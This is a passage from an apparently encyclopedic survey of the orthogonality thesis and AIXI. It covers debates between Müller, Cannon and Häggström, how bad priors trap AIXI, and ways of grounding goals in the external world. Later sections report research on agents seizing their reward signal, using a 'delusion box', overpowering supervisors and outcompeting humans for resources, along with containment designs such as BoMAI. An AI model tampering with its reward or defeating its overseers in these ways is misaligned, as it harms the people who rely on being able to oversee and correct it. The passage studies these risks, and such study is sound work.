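Some philosophers use "rationality" to require reasonable ends as well as effective means. Bostrom discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man with *Future-Tuesday-Indifference*, who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about those on future Tuesdays. On Monday, he would choose agony on Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit argued that this pattern of concern is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and claims only that the man could be faultless at prediction and planning, and therefore highly intelligent.

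The man is harder to construct than a paperclip maximizer because his preferences depend on the day. On Monday he prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday, but on Tuesday morning he would gladly swap them, so no fixed utility function over his pains describes what he wants on both days. If he plans well, he will foresee this on Monday and make the appointment impossible to cancel. Exhaustive search can handle a simpler agent that doesn't care about pain on Tuesdays even when they arrive, because its utility is the negative of its total pain on the other six days.

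Defining intelligence to exclude agents such as paperclip maximizers would not make them any less powerful. Yudkowsky argues that if an agent can build Dyson spheres (vast structures that capture a star's energy), it doesn't matter whether our definitions let us call it intelligent or its ends reasonable. Bostrom similarly prefers the thin concept of intelligence because it is most useful for working out what different systems would do.

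This reply answers an objection that is only about words. It doesn't address the stronger claim that a mind can't become very good at choosing means without also becoming good at judging ends, perhaps because both depend on the same ability to weigh reasons. Someone who holds this view expects a paperclip maximizer to be worse at something measurable, such as engineering or prediction. Exhaustive search and AIXI are counterexamples among idealized agents, since they choose means perfectly without any procedure for judging ends, but physical minds might still be different.

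Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. An agent might reason faultlessly about how to achieve its goals but lack some other faculty needed to fully understand those facts. This defence works if an agent can predict and plan well without that faculty, as AIXI does.

### Müller and Cannon's charge of ambiguity

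Müller and Cannon are concerned with what happens when the thesis becomes a premise in a larger argument. They reconstruct the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction as follows:

- *Singularity claim*: people could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would then be unable to control it.
- *Orthogonality thesis*: an AI could have any goals, however intelligent it was.
- *Conclusion*: superintelligent AI is an *existential risk*, meaning that it could wipe out humanity.

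Müller and Cannon think that both premises of the argument for existential risk from AI are true on a charitable reading, but that the two readings use "intelligence" in different senses. The singularity claim is about *general intelligence*, which is the kind humans have, and more of it. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find means to a goal that the agent doesn't question. An argument is invalid if its central word changes meaning between premises, so they try using a single meaning for both.

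Müller and Cannon find the orthogonality thesis implausible if "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout. Humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a poor way to spend a life. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a mind with far greater general intelligence than ours could not do the same.

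If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout, Müller and Cannon doubt the singularity claim. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but it is not a threat because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account things outside the game, such as its electricity supply or its opponent's weaknesses. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine able to widen its view like the general already has general intelligence, and ask why it would not also reflect on its own goal.

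Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary "AlphaGo+++" that is superintelligent at achieving its goals. People who warn of existential risk expect it to realize that it can't win if somebody turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider this distinction arbitrary.

### Häggström's answer

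In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He doubts that any part of intelligence lies outside instrumental intelligence, because he can't think of one that wouldn't serve some goal.

He defends the singularity claim by arguing that looking beyond the board is a way of winning. A Go program that thinks about its electricity supply is still reasoning about means. The example of the general seems to support him, since the general abandons the battle to win the war and never asks whether the war is worth winning. AIXI also supports him, because it considers every computable environment that fits its experience but has no step for assessing its utility function. It therefore combines an unlimited range of thought with a fixed goal, which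 Müller and Cannon suggest no kind of intelligence can do. But the example of AIXI can't establish that superintelligent AI is a *realistic* prospect, which the singularity claim also requires.

His defence of the orthogonality thesis begins by distinguishing two meanings of "accessible": a mind can consider a thought, or it will accept it. A superintelligent machine can consider any thought that humans can, but greater intelligence makes it less likely to accept false ones, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether it accepts that killing all humans has negative utility depends on what "negative utility" means. If it means fewer wins at Go, the thought is false when killing all humans leaves the number of wins unchanged. If it means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the machine may well agree and carry on anyway, because it doesn't care about pleasure or suffering.

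Müller and Cannon list thoughts that the machine supposedly cannot have, including that stabbing a human hurts them and should therefore be avoided. A superintelligent machine would correctly predict that stabbing hurts, whatever its goals, but whether it concludes that it should avoid stabbing depends on those goals.

Häggström also takes up four ways in which the thesis could survive if intelligence is general, all of which Müller and Cannon had dismissed as contrary to human experience:

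- *The agent can't reflect on its goals.* He rejects this, because a superintelligent agent can do whatever humans can.
- *It can reflect but doesn't.* He expects it to think about its instrumental goals constantly, and leaves open how often it would think about its final goal.
- *It reflects but never revises its final goal.* He thinks this is nearly right. A paperclip maximizer that wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the standard it has is the number of paperclips. Keeping its goal will usually win. An exception would be a threat from a more powerful AI to destroy every paperclip unless it changed its goal.
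- *It revises its goal but doesn't act on the new one.* He rejects this as a contradiction, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-maximizing machine couldn't recognize that protecting ecosystems is simply a better goal. Häggström replied that if the machine switched for that reason, its goal had always been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not to maximize them. This reply makes the thesis trivial again, since no change of goal could count as evidence against it. Häggström concedes that his argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

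Armstrong's distinction between prescriptive and descriptive utility functions offers a way to avoid making the thesis true by definition. We can identify the machine's original goal by the function that its designers wrote into it and that it uses to choose its actions. If every highly capable machine with a utility function for paperclips ended up protecting ecosystems, we could then observe that the thesis was false.

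Häggström accepts that most of his reasoning would fail if three contested philosophical claims were all true: that there is an objectively correct morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and that discovering it compels the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the *Moral Realism Tall Order*. Following a suggestion from Armstrong, he also considers intermediate possibilities. Reflection might lead every superintelligent agent to one of a limited number of goals, depending on its starting goal. Designers would then have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis implies but could still influence the result.

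Even the full Tall Order would not guarantee human survival, since the correct morality might require replacing people with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram. Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but gives it some probability, which lowers his estimate of the risk. He still puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at around 10%, for reasons that go well beyond this argument. Müller and Cannon also believe that highly capable instrumental AI, which they don't count as general superintelligence, could cause very significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly.

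## How far AIXI's competence depends on its prior

AIXI plans perfectly, but the probabilities it uses come from the lengths of programs, which depend on the programming language. The shortest program that prints the digits of π might take a thousand bits in one language and three bits in another that has a built-in command for π. Choosing a language amounts to choosing the universal Turing machine that runs the programs, and there is no agreed way to make this choice. If AIXI is brilliant with one machine and hopeless with another, premise 2 of the constructive argument, that the constructed agent is highly intelligent, needs a qualification.

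### Why prediction survives a change of language

The choice of universal machine has little effect on prediction. Any universal machine can run programs written for another if it first reads a compiler, a fixed piece of code that translates between the two languages. If the compiler is c bits long, a sequence with a K-bit program in the first language has a program of at most K + c bits in the second. Solomonoff's method can make at most as many bad predictions as there are bits in the sequence's shortest program, so changing the language adds at most c to this limit. With a 1,000-bit program and a 50-bit compiler, the limit rises from 1,000 to at most 1,050.

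Leike and Hutter show that no result of this kind, called an invariance theorem, can hold for AIXI. A predictor sees the next bit even when it guesses wrong, so each wrong guess reduces the weight of the programs that made it. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so if a false belief keeps it from trying an action, it never collects the evidence that would correct the belief.

### The indifference prior

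Leike and Hutter's first bad prior makes every policy optimal for an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The machine that defines this prior reads the first m bits of every program as a key and the rest as an ordinary program. If the key's bit for a given step is 1, the machine flips the agent's action at that step before passing it to the ordinary program.

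All keys are equally long, so they have the same weight. A separate bit of the key decides whether the machine swaps the agent's action at each step, so the agent expects a swap with probability one half each time. The ordinary program receives a random string of actions whatever the agent does, so every course of action leads to the same percepts with the same probabilities. If the left lever gives a reward on the first pull, the agent learns nothing about which lever will give one on the second. AIXI's behaviour therefore depends only on its rule for breaking ties.

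This machine is contrived. Its shortest program has more bits than the agent's life has steps, and a longer life would require a new machine. It would also make the guarantee for prediction useless, because the bound would allow more than m errors in m steps.

### The dogmatic prior

The second bad prior, the *dogmatic prior*, needs no such long programs. For any computable policy π and small number ε, it gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves exactly as AIXI's ordinary mixture ξ predicts as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, this environment gives a reward of 0 forever after, which is the hell of Hutter's example. The rest of the weight goes to ξ itself, with the two weights in the ratio 1 to ε.

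Let π be the policy "always pull the left lever", and let ε be 0.01. The true reward is 0.1 for each pull of the left lever and 0.9 for each pull of the right. Total reward is scaled so that receiving 1 at every step gives a total of 1. Suppose the expected reward from the left lever under ξ is also 0.1.

1. After rescaling, the threatening environment has a probability of 1/1.01, or about 0.99, and ξ has the remaining 0.0099.
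2. Pulling left forever is worth 0.1, because the two hypotheses agree about it.
3. Pulling right is worth 0 if the threat is real and at most 1 if it isn't, so its expected value is at most 0.0099.
4. The agent pulls left. It sees what both hypotheses predicted, so their probabilities don't change, and it faces the same calculation at the next step.

The agent pulls the left lever for the rest of its life and collects a ninth of the reward it could have had. Its predictions about its own experience are always correct, as Hutter's theorem guarantees, and it makes no planning errors. It would try the right lever only if it came to expect almost nothing from the left.

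Leike and Hutter's bound implies that the ordinary machine's programs need only about seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine when ε is 0.01. Those seven bits lead a predictor to make at most seven more bad guesses, but they can make AIXI lose almost all of its reward.

Insisting on a natural machine may not exclude such priors. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to find one by asking how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the stationary distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. Another proposal is to accept only machines with short compilers to and from some standard machine. This still requires choosing the standard machine, and a dogmatic prior for a policy as simple as "always pull left" might pass the test anyway.

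A bad prior can also make AIXI fail at ordinary tasks. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than random guessing. An agent that looks only one step ahead avoids this problem because it ignores the threat to later rewards. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also describes a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXI-tl, a resource-limited variant of AIXI, from taking any action.

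### What remains of AIXI's optimality

The Legg-Hutter measure scores a policy by its expected reward under a universal prior. AIXI scores highest only if it uses the same prior as the measure, and a dogmatic prior can bring its score close to the minimum. A table can list the first k actions, for every possible history, of the agent that minimizes this expected reward. With discounting and a large enough k, later rewards hardly matter, so a program that follows the table scores close to the minimum. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for that program scores almost as low, even though it maximizes expected reward by its own estimate.

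AIXI can also score badly if the prior used to measure its performance changes. Whatever AIXI's first action is, some universal prior gives nearly all its weight to an environment where that action leads to the minimum reward forever and every other action leads to the maximum reward forever. Under this prior, AIXI scores close to 0, and any policy with a different first action scores close to 1. For any chosen margin, there is also a prior under which a policy of doing nothing scores within that margin of the maximum.

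Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the prior, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, even one that always takes the same action, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a rival gets more reward than a policy π in some environment, the two must at some point act differently after the same history. Another environment reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, and 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program has to contain only one history and one action. The rival gets less reward than π there, so no rival can do better than π in one environment and at least as well in all the others.

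A more demanding standard, *asymptotic optimality*, requires the value of the agent's actions to approach the best value still available to it as time passes. Leike and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 and 2013 that AIXI fails to meet this standard in some computable environments. An agent that discounts the future has to start exploiting what it knows before it has explored enough, and any bias from its prior then persists.

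Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores more, and this makes it asymptotically optimal in a weak sense whichever machine defines its prior. Its average shortfall from the best available value shrinks to zero. No policy can meet the strong form of the standard, in which the shortfall itself must vanish. But BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard while earning nothing. If it is trapped in "hell", where no action earns any reward, its shortfall is zero because no policy could do better there. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and they leave open what a good standard of optimality would be.

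### Whether a bad prior favours some goals

These results weaken premise 2, but they count against the orthogonality thesis only if they weaken the premise for some goals and not for others. Leike and Hutter proved them for reward, the goal Hutter designed AIXI to have, so they give no reason to think AIXI pursues its original goal more competently than it would pursue a replacement.

A single prior can stop an agent with one goal from learning but not an agent with another. Suppose an agent that wants as little reward as possible has the dogmatic prior from the lever example. It expects a departure from the left lever to bring a reward of 0 forever, so it pulls right at once. It receives 0.9, rules out the environment it expected, and can then learn normally. A reward maximizer with the same prior never pulls right, so it never discovers the error. Under a mirror-image prior, where any departure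 from the right lever is expected to bring a reward of 1 forever, the minimizer is the one that gets stuck and the maximizer can learn.

| What the prior expects | Reward maximizer | Reward minimizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 forever after leaving the left lever | Stays left and gets 0.1 | Pulls right and discovers its mistake |
| 1 forever after leaving the right lever | Pulls left and discovers its mistake | Stays right and gets 0.9 |

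A prior under which a clip maximizer expects no more clips after a departure could trap it in a similar way. Goals that concern only the agent's own actions are an exception. An agent that wants to pull the left lever as often as possible will do so under any of these priors, including the indifference prior, because it needs no knowledge of its environment. This makes such goals easier to achieve, but it doesn't show that a highly intelligent agent couldn't have other goals.

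The thesis requires some capable agent for each goal, so whoever constructs the agent may choose its prior as well as its utility function. Premise 2 should therefore say that AIXI is highly intelligent *with a suitable prior*. Nobody has proved that a natural-looking language gives AIXI such a prior, and without a further assumption about the universal Turing machine, Leike and Hutter can't show even that AIXI succeeds in every slot-machine problem. The claim that AIXI is intelligent therefore rests partly on judgement. Exhaustive search is unaffected because it starts with a correct model.

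### A prior can do the work of a goal

Leike and Hutter show that for any policy, there is a prior under which it is the only optimal policy for a reward-seeking agent with a finite lifetime. The earlier result was that every policy maximizes some utility function. Here the goal stays fixed, and changing the agent's beliefs can produce any behaviour.

Suppose π is an excellent policy for making paperclips, one that copes with shortages and broken machines. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for π also makes paperclips, so it passes Armstrong's informal test for having paperclips as a goal. But its final goal is reward, and it makes clips because its prior implies that deviating from π would probably end all future reward. If clip-making stopped producing reward and the agent's expected reward fell below a threshold ε, it might stop making clips, while a true clip maximizer would continue. If ε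 is small enough and the agent's lifetime is finite, its expected reward never falls that low, and the two agents can be told apart only by inspecting their programs.

This is a further reason to identify the agent's goal by the function it uses to choose actions, as premise 3 requires. It also means that a designer cannot determine what the machine will do by choosing its utility function alone.

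### Bennett's argument from embodiment

In *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett (2025) sets out to refute the thesis, starting from the dependence of AIXI's competence on the reference machine.

1. Changing the universal Turing machine can make AIXI perform arbitrarily well or badly.
2. This machine is a form of embodiment, because it interprets everything AIXI does. All agents depend on their embodiment in the same way.
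3. No body is neutral between goals. Just as every policy can be optimal with the right body, every body can be optimal for the right goal.
4. Intelligence therefore depends on embodiment and embodiment on goals, so intelligence and goals are not independent.

This criticism comes from a wider objection to treating a mind as software. In a survey, *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Bennett writes success as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ the hardware that runs it, and f₃ the environment, including the people who judge the result. A change to f₂ or f₃ can turn success into failure, so he argues that claims about f₁ alone are pointless. Bennett (2023) calls the mistake *computational dualism* because software and hardware take the place of mental and physical substance. His alternative describes software, hardware and environment together and treats a system's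 purpose as what it does.

Leike and Hutter's theorems support the first step, but the second is less secure. In AIXI's formula, the reference machine only sets the starting weights of hypotheses, and pulling the left lever has the same effect whichever machine is used. The machine is more like a set of inborn beliefs than a body. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) goes further and denies that computers are embodied in the relevant sense, because one can swap the hardware without changing the result of a computation. This doesn't remove the dependence Bennett starts from, because two machines can compute all the same results but require programs of different lengths, and AIXI's weights depend on program length.

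Even if every agent depends on a body, and every body suits some goals better than others, that doesn't refute the thesis that Bostrom and Armstrong defend. Bennett's third step says that for every body there is a goal it serves well. To refute the thesis, he would need to show that there is a goal no highly intelligent agent could have in any body. His own remark that every policy can be optimal with the right body suggests there is no such goal, since the builder of a paperclip maximizer could look for a body suited to making paperclips.

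Bennett defines the thesis as the claim that intelligence and goals are independent, which he called the *strong* orthogonality thesis in the first version of his preprint. His argument is effective against the view that any goal can be put into a fixed machine without affecting its performance, and the table of levers illustrates it. But Armstrong defends only an existence claim, not a claim about a fixed machine.

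Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, that wanting paperclips adds no difficulty beyond that of making them, also survives. If one agent wants paperclips for their own sake and another makes them because aliens pay for each, and both have the same body, then a body that is clumsy with wire hampers both equally. Bennett could refute Yudkowsky by finding a body in which the paid agent does better, but a body's bias towards some tasks doesn't by itself give the paid agent an advantage.

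## From reward signals to goals about the external world

Premise 3 of the constructive argument is that the agent has the supplied utility function as its final goal. A paperclip maximizer is supposed to want paperclips, which are objects in the world, but AIXI's formula refers only to actions, observations and rewards. Armstrong encountered this problem in 2012, when he posted a draft of his paper on the discussion site LessWrong. In the draft, he treats any goal as equivalent to maximizing a utility function, and says that AIXI is the best possible agent for whichever function it is given.

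A commenter replied that this was false. AIXI as Hutter defined it can maximize only a reward that arrives through its senses. A designer could replace the reward with another function of the agent's sensory data, but not with a function of the external world's future, because AIXI has no fixed way of describing that world. Armstrong thanked the commenter for the correction and said he would see what he could rescue.

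In the published 2013 paper, Armstrong narrows the claim to say that any *measurable* goal can be paired with a reward signal. He grants in a footnote that measuring a goal raises the *symbol grounding problem*, the question of how a symbol inside a system comes to refer to something outside it, but he sets the problem aside. He also adds the calculator outside the universe, and he drops "trivially" from the draft's statement that the thesis "seems trivially true" for idealized agents.

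### Why a reward maximizer would seize the signal

Suppose a supervisor looks into a tray at every step and sends AIXI a reward of 0.2 for each new paperclip, up to a maximum of 1. According to Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), such an arrangement works only if doing the intended task brings more reward than anything else the agent could do. An agent that can tamper with the wire that carries the reward, or overpower the supervisor, could get reward without making paperclips. AIXI scores every plan open to it, including plans that put a 1 on the wire at every step, and its formula has no term that marks such a plan as cheating. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter call seizing the reward in this way *reward hijacking* and describe it as simply the correct behaviour for a reward maximizer. It is also commonly called *wireheading*, after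 rats that neglected to eat because they could activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates what the designer wants from what the agent receives. Each state s of the world has a true utility u\*(s), and the agent receives the reward

r = dₛ(u\*(s))

where dₛ is a "delusion function" that depends on the state. Normally dₛ returns its input unchanged. If the agent has altered its sensor so that it always reports 1, dₛ returns 1 whatever the true utility is. An agent that maximizes r can therefore succeed either by raising u\*(s) or by reaching a state with a more generous dₛ.

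*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, includes a small grid world in which one tile lets the agent replace all its later rewards with about 10¹⁶. The ordinary rewards on the grid never add up to nearly that much, so a reward maximizer that knows about the tile should go there.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) works out when an agent would choose to deceive itself. It places a *delusion box* between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a short program, which the box runs on the incoming percept before passing the result to the agent. The agent assigns probability p to the box's existence.

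Let r̄ be the average reward the agent expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Ring and Orseau compare a low estimate of the value of using the box with a high estimate of the value of leaving it alone:

Using the box: at least p × 1

Leaving it alone: at most p × r̄ + (1 − p) × 1

The agent is certain to use the box when p > 1/(2 − r̄), because using it is then worth more than leaving it alone. If making three clips per step earns r̄ = 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. With p = 0.8, using the box is worth at least 0.8 and leaving it alone at most 0.68.

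This comparison favours honest work, because it assumes that the agent would receive the maximum reward in a world without a box. A more realistic agent would try the box much sooner. Suppose it has 100 steps left, making clips earns it 0.6 per step whether or not the box exists, and trying to use a box that isn't there loses one step's reward. The agent gets 60 if it never tries. If it tries at once, it gets 100 if the box exists and 99 × 0.6 = 59.4 if it doesn't, so trying is worthwhile if p, the probability that the box exists, is above about 1.5%.

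Replacing the reward with a goal does not stop an agent from falsifying its inputs if it judges success by its observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached the goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose honest work needs 10 steps to produce the right observations, while the delusion box can display them in 3 with probability p. Using the box is then worth at least p × 2⁻³ and honest work at most 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent uses the box if p is greater than 1/128. To do this, it must replace its observations of the world, whereas a reward maximizer can falsify only the reward and still observe everything else.

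An agent that wants to predict its percepts correctly also uses the box to feed itself an easily predictable sequence. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which wants percepts that rule out as many hypotheses as possible, avoids constant use of the box, because it learns little about the world from percepts it has written itself. Ring and Orseau present these results as statements with supporting arguments, not as theorems, and they assume that the agent has already explored enough to make p as high as necessary.

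### An ambiguity that no observation removes

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that the data used to teach an agent to value paperclips rather than the reward signal will always be ambiguous. When people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and "no observation can refute that".

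In the workshop, one hypothesis is that reward depends on the clips in the tray, and another is that it depends on the number on the wire. Both fit a year of honest work equally well. Suppose the agent gives each a probability of ½ and again has 100 steps left. Putting a 1 on the wire is worth 100 if the wire hypothesis is true and 59.4 if the clip hypothesis is true, for an average of 79.7. Honest work is worth 60, so the agent experiments. It then receives a reward of 1, which only the wire hypothesis predicted.

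The argument needs several assumptions. The agent has to be at least as good as a human at thinking of hypotheses, and it has to understand the benefits and drawbacks of experiments. It must not start with a strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended, and the experiment must have only small drawbacks. The agent's possible actions have to be varied enough to include some way of intervening. Finally, people may try to stop the agent, so Cohen and colleagues assume that an advanced agent can probably beat a weaker player at any winnable game.

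AIXI easily meets the assumptions about hypotheses and experiments. Whether it has a bias towards the intended hypothesis depends on its prior. A dogmatic prior could make it leave the reward wire alone forever, but its final goal would still be reward. Whether the assumptions about intervening and winning hold depends on the agent's circumstances, so an AIXI that could only pull one lever might never be able to seize anything.

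Critics of the argument point out that a monk can know that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation and still refuse them, because they would change what he cares about. This objection is reasonable for agents whose training has given them goals other than reward, but it doesn't apply to AIXI, which maximizes reward by definition.

Seizing control of its reward signal would not make a reward maximizer less capable. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. AIXI therefore still combines high intelligence with an unusual final goal, but that goal is the same whether the supervisor rewards it for making paperclips or staples.

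Designers can also try to keep the signal out of the agent's reach. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter describe BoMAI, an agent that cares only about reward in the current episode and runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room. By the time the agent's actions can affect the outside world, it has received all the reward it cares about, so taking over the world would gain it nothing. BoMAI might do any task the operator sets, but only as a means to reward.

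### Scoring what the agent observes

The alternative is to change what the agent's utility depends on. Suppose the workshop agent knows that it has three options, with these results:

| Action | Reward received | Clips on camera | Clips in the tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the machine | 0.6 | 3 | 3 |
| Rewire the signal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Play a film to the camera | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

AIXI rewires its reward signal, whereas the *observation-utility maximizers* that Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 have no reward signal and apply a utility function of their own to their history. Such an agent judges possible futures by its current utility function, so it has no reason to care what value a reward signal would have later. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter apply a similar idea to agents that have reward functions. They call it *current-RF optimization*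 (RF stands for "reward function") and say that it removes the problem of agents tampering with that function.

Dewey's utility functions can take actions into account, but the simplest ones depend only on observations. If the function counts paperclips on camera, the agent plays the camera a film of paperclips, which satisfies its goal completely because the goal refers only to images. A more sophisticated function of observations could include tests for trickery, but it would still give a real tray of paperclips and a perfect imitation the same score. A comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a utility function restricted to a sensory channel is either wrong or has "a second induction system hidden inside it". A function that rewards real paperclips has to include a way of inferring from the percepts what is in the tray.

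### Scoring a learned model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, makes that second system explicit. His agent calculates utility as follows.

1. It finds the single most probable program q for its environment, given its history and a preference for short programs.
2. It works out the probability of each possible sequence z of internal states of q, given the history.
3. It averages the utility of those sequences:

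u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

In the workshop, the model would include the tray, the camera and the film. The agent would know that it had started the film, so the images would not change its estimate of how many clips are in the tray, and it would run the machine. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. He can't see them, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he would avoid any delusion that kept him from knowing how they are.

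The goal now refers to something in the agent's model, which the agent hasn't learned yet when the designer defines the goal. The designer therefore has to supply specifications, such as descriptions, pictures or tables of numbers, for the agent to match to parts of the model later. If they match nothing, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard says supplying specifications is unnecessary when the designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, and impossible when the designer knows nothing about it. He places the physical world between these extremes.

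False percepts can still satisfy the goal in two ways. First, the agent's model may be wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* describes someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. Second, the agent may have an accurate model but match the goal to the wrong part of it. Pictures of paperclips fit both the part that represents the clips and the part that represents the camera's image. An agent that matched them to the image would play the film even though it knew the tray was empty.

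Because Hibbard's agent relies on one model, it also plans less well than AIXI. Suppose that three models have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and that a new machine would make 10 clips if the first is correct and destroy 10 if either of the others is. Switching the machine on would lose 2 clips on average, but an agent that uses only the most probable model would switch it on. Hibbard supports his proposal with two worked examples and acknowledges that he has not proved that any broad class of agents avoids deluding itself.

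### Scoring whole histories

Averaging over all the models avoids this mistake, and it turns a goal about the world into a utility function over histories, which utility-based AIXI accepts. Suppose that for every environment program q and every complete history h, a function N(q, h) gives the number of paperclips in q's world. Define

u(h) = Σ w(q) · N(q, h) / Σ w(q)

where both sums run over the programs that fit h. This is the expected number of clips given everything the agent has done and seen. Leaving aside programs that stop producing output, the expected utility of a policy π is

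Σₕ ξ(h | π) · u(h) = Σ_q w(q) · N(q, h_q)

where h_q is the history that π would produce in q. The two sides are equal because ξ(h | π) is the total weight of the programs that produce h under π, which cancels the denominator of u(h). The agent's utility function takes only actions and percepts as input, yet the agent maximizes the expected number of actual clips.

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to program A, in which the machine makes 3 clips, and 0.2 to program B, in which the machine is broken and the camera shows an old picture of 3 clips. If the agent runs the machine and sees 3 clips, the utility is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4. If it plays the film and sees 1,000 clips, the utility is 0, because the history records that it played the film. The agent therefore runs the machine.

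If B is true, false percepts will satisfy this agent, and it may never find out. The same could happen to a person who cares about real paperclips. But this agent has a reason to check its percepts. Suppose a spare machine reliably makes 2 clips. Knowing whether the main machine works would raise the expected number of clips from 2.4 to 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8, so the agent would give up as much as 0.4 of a clip for a reliable test. An agent that counts clips on camera would give up nothing for the test, because it would see 3 clips from the main machine whether or not the machine works.

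So utility functions over histories can express goals about the external world. But nobody has supplied the function N, which has to find the paperclips in any program that might describe the world.

### Finding a diamond in a program

The *diamond-maximizer problem* is to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if it had unlimited computing power. Diamond is meant to be an easy case because, unlike human welfare, it has a short definition, roughly carbon atoms each bonded to four others.

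The difficulty comes from what AIXI counts as a hypothesis. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* describes Solomonoff's method as treating the world as a mechanism that outputs the agent's experiences. The agent compares only this output with its percepts, so programs that print the same percepts fit equally well, whatever happens inside them. One program might keep a list of atoms and their positions. Another might keep a table of field strengths, where an atom is a complicated pattern spread over many entries. A third might calculate the percepts by a shortcut in which no step corresponds to an atom. None of them has a variable labelled "carbon", and the designer doesn't know which the evidence will favour.

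A detector that searches for list entries with six protons and four neighbours finds the diamonds in the first program but misses them in the second. A more permissive detector finds diamonds where there are none, because almost any long string of bits describes a diamond under some decoding.

An agent whose detector misses diamonds can choose badly. Suppose the detector can read only the program with the list of atoms, which now has a probability of 0.01, while the program with fields has a probability of 0.99. Press 1 would make 100 diamonds if the first program is right and none if the second is. Press 2 would make 50 if the first is right and 80 if the second is. The agent counts no diamonds in the second program, so it values press 1 at 0.01 × 100 = 1 and press 2 at 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. It chooses press 1 based only on a program that it considers almost certainly wrong, although press 2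 would make an average of 0.5 + 0.99 × 80 = 79.7 diamonds.

Suppose a designer instead requires every program to print a hidden number along with each percept, and defines N as that number. This makes N easy to calculate but gives the agent no way to learn about diamonds. For any program that fits the evidence, others print the same percepts with different hidden numbers, and the agent can't tell these programs apart because it never sees the hidden numbers. Its estimates of N would depend on which combinations of percepts and hidden numbers happen to have short programs.

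### Carrying a goal over to a new model

An agent with a well-defined goal can face the same problem when it learns. An agent's ontology is the set of states or objects that its model describes. If the agent defines its goal in one ontology and then adopts a better one, the goal may become undefined. Peter de Blanc called this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He suggests looking for a map between the two models under which they behave as similarly as possible, and using it to transfer the utilities.

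Suppose an agent's old model says that a tray is either empty or full. The action "make" fills it, the action "clear" empties it, and the agent wants it full. The new model has three states: empty, full of steel clips, and full of brass clips. If the new empty state corresponds to the old empty state and both new full states correspond to the old full state, every change in the new model matches one in the old, so both new full states inherit the old full state's utility. Matching the new empty state to the old full state, and the new full states to the old empty state, doesn't work because "make" would then seem to empty the tray.

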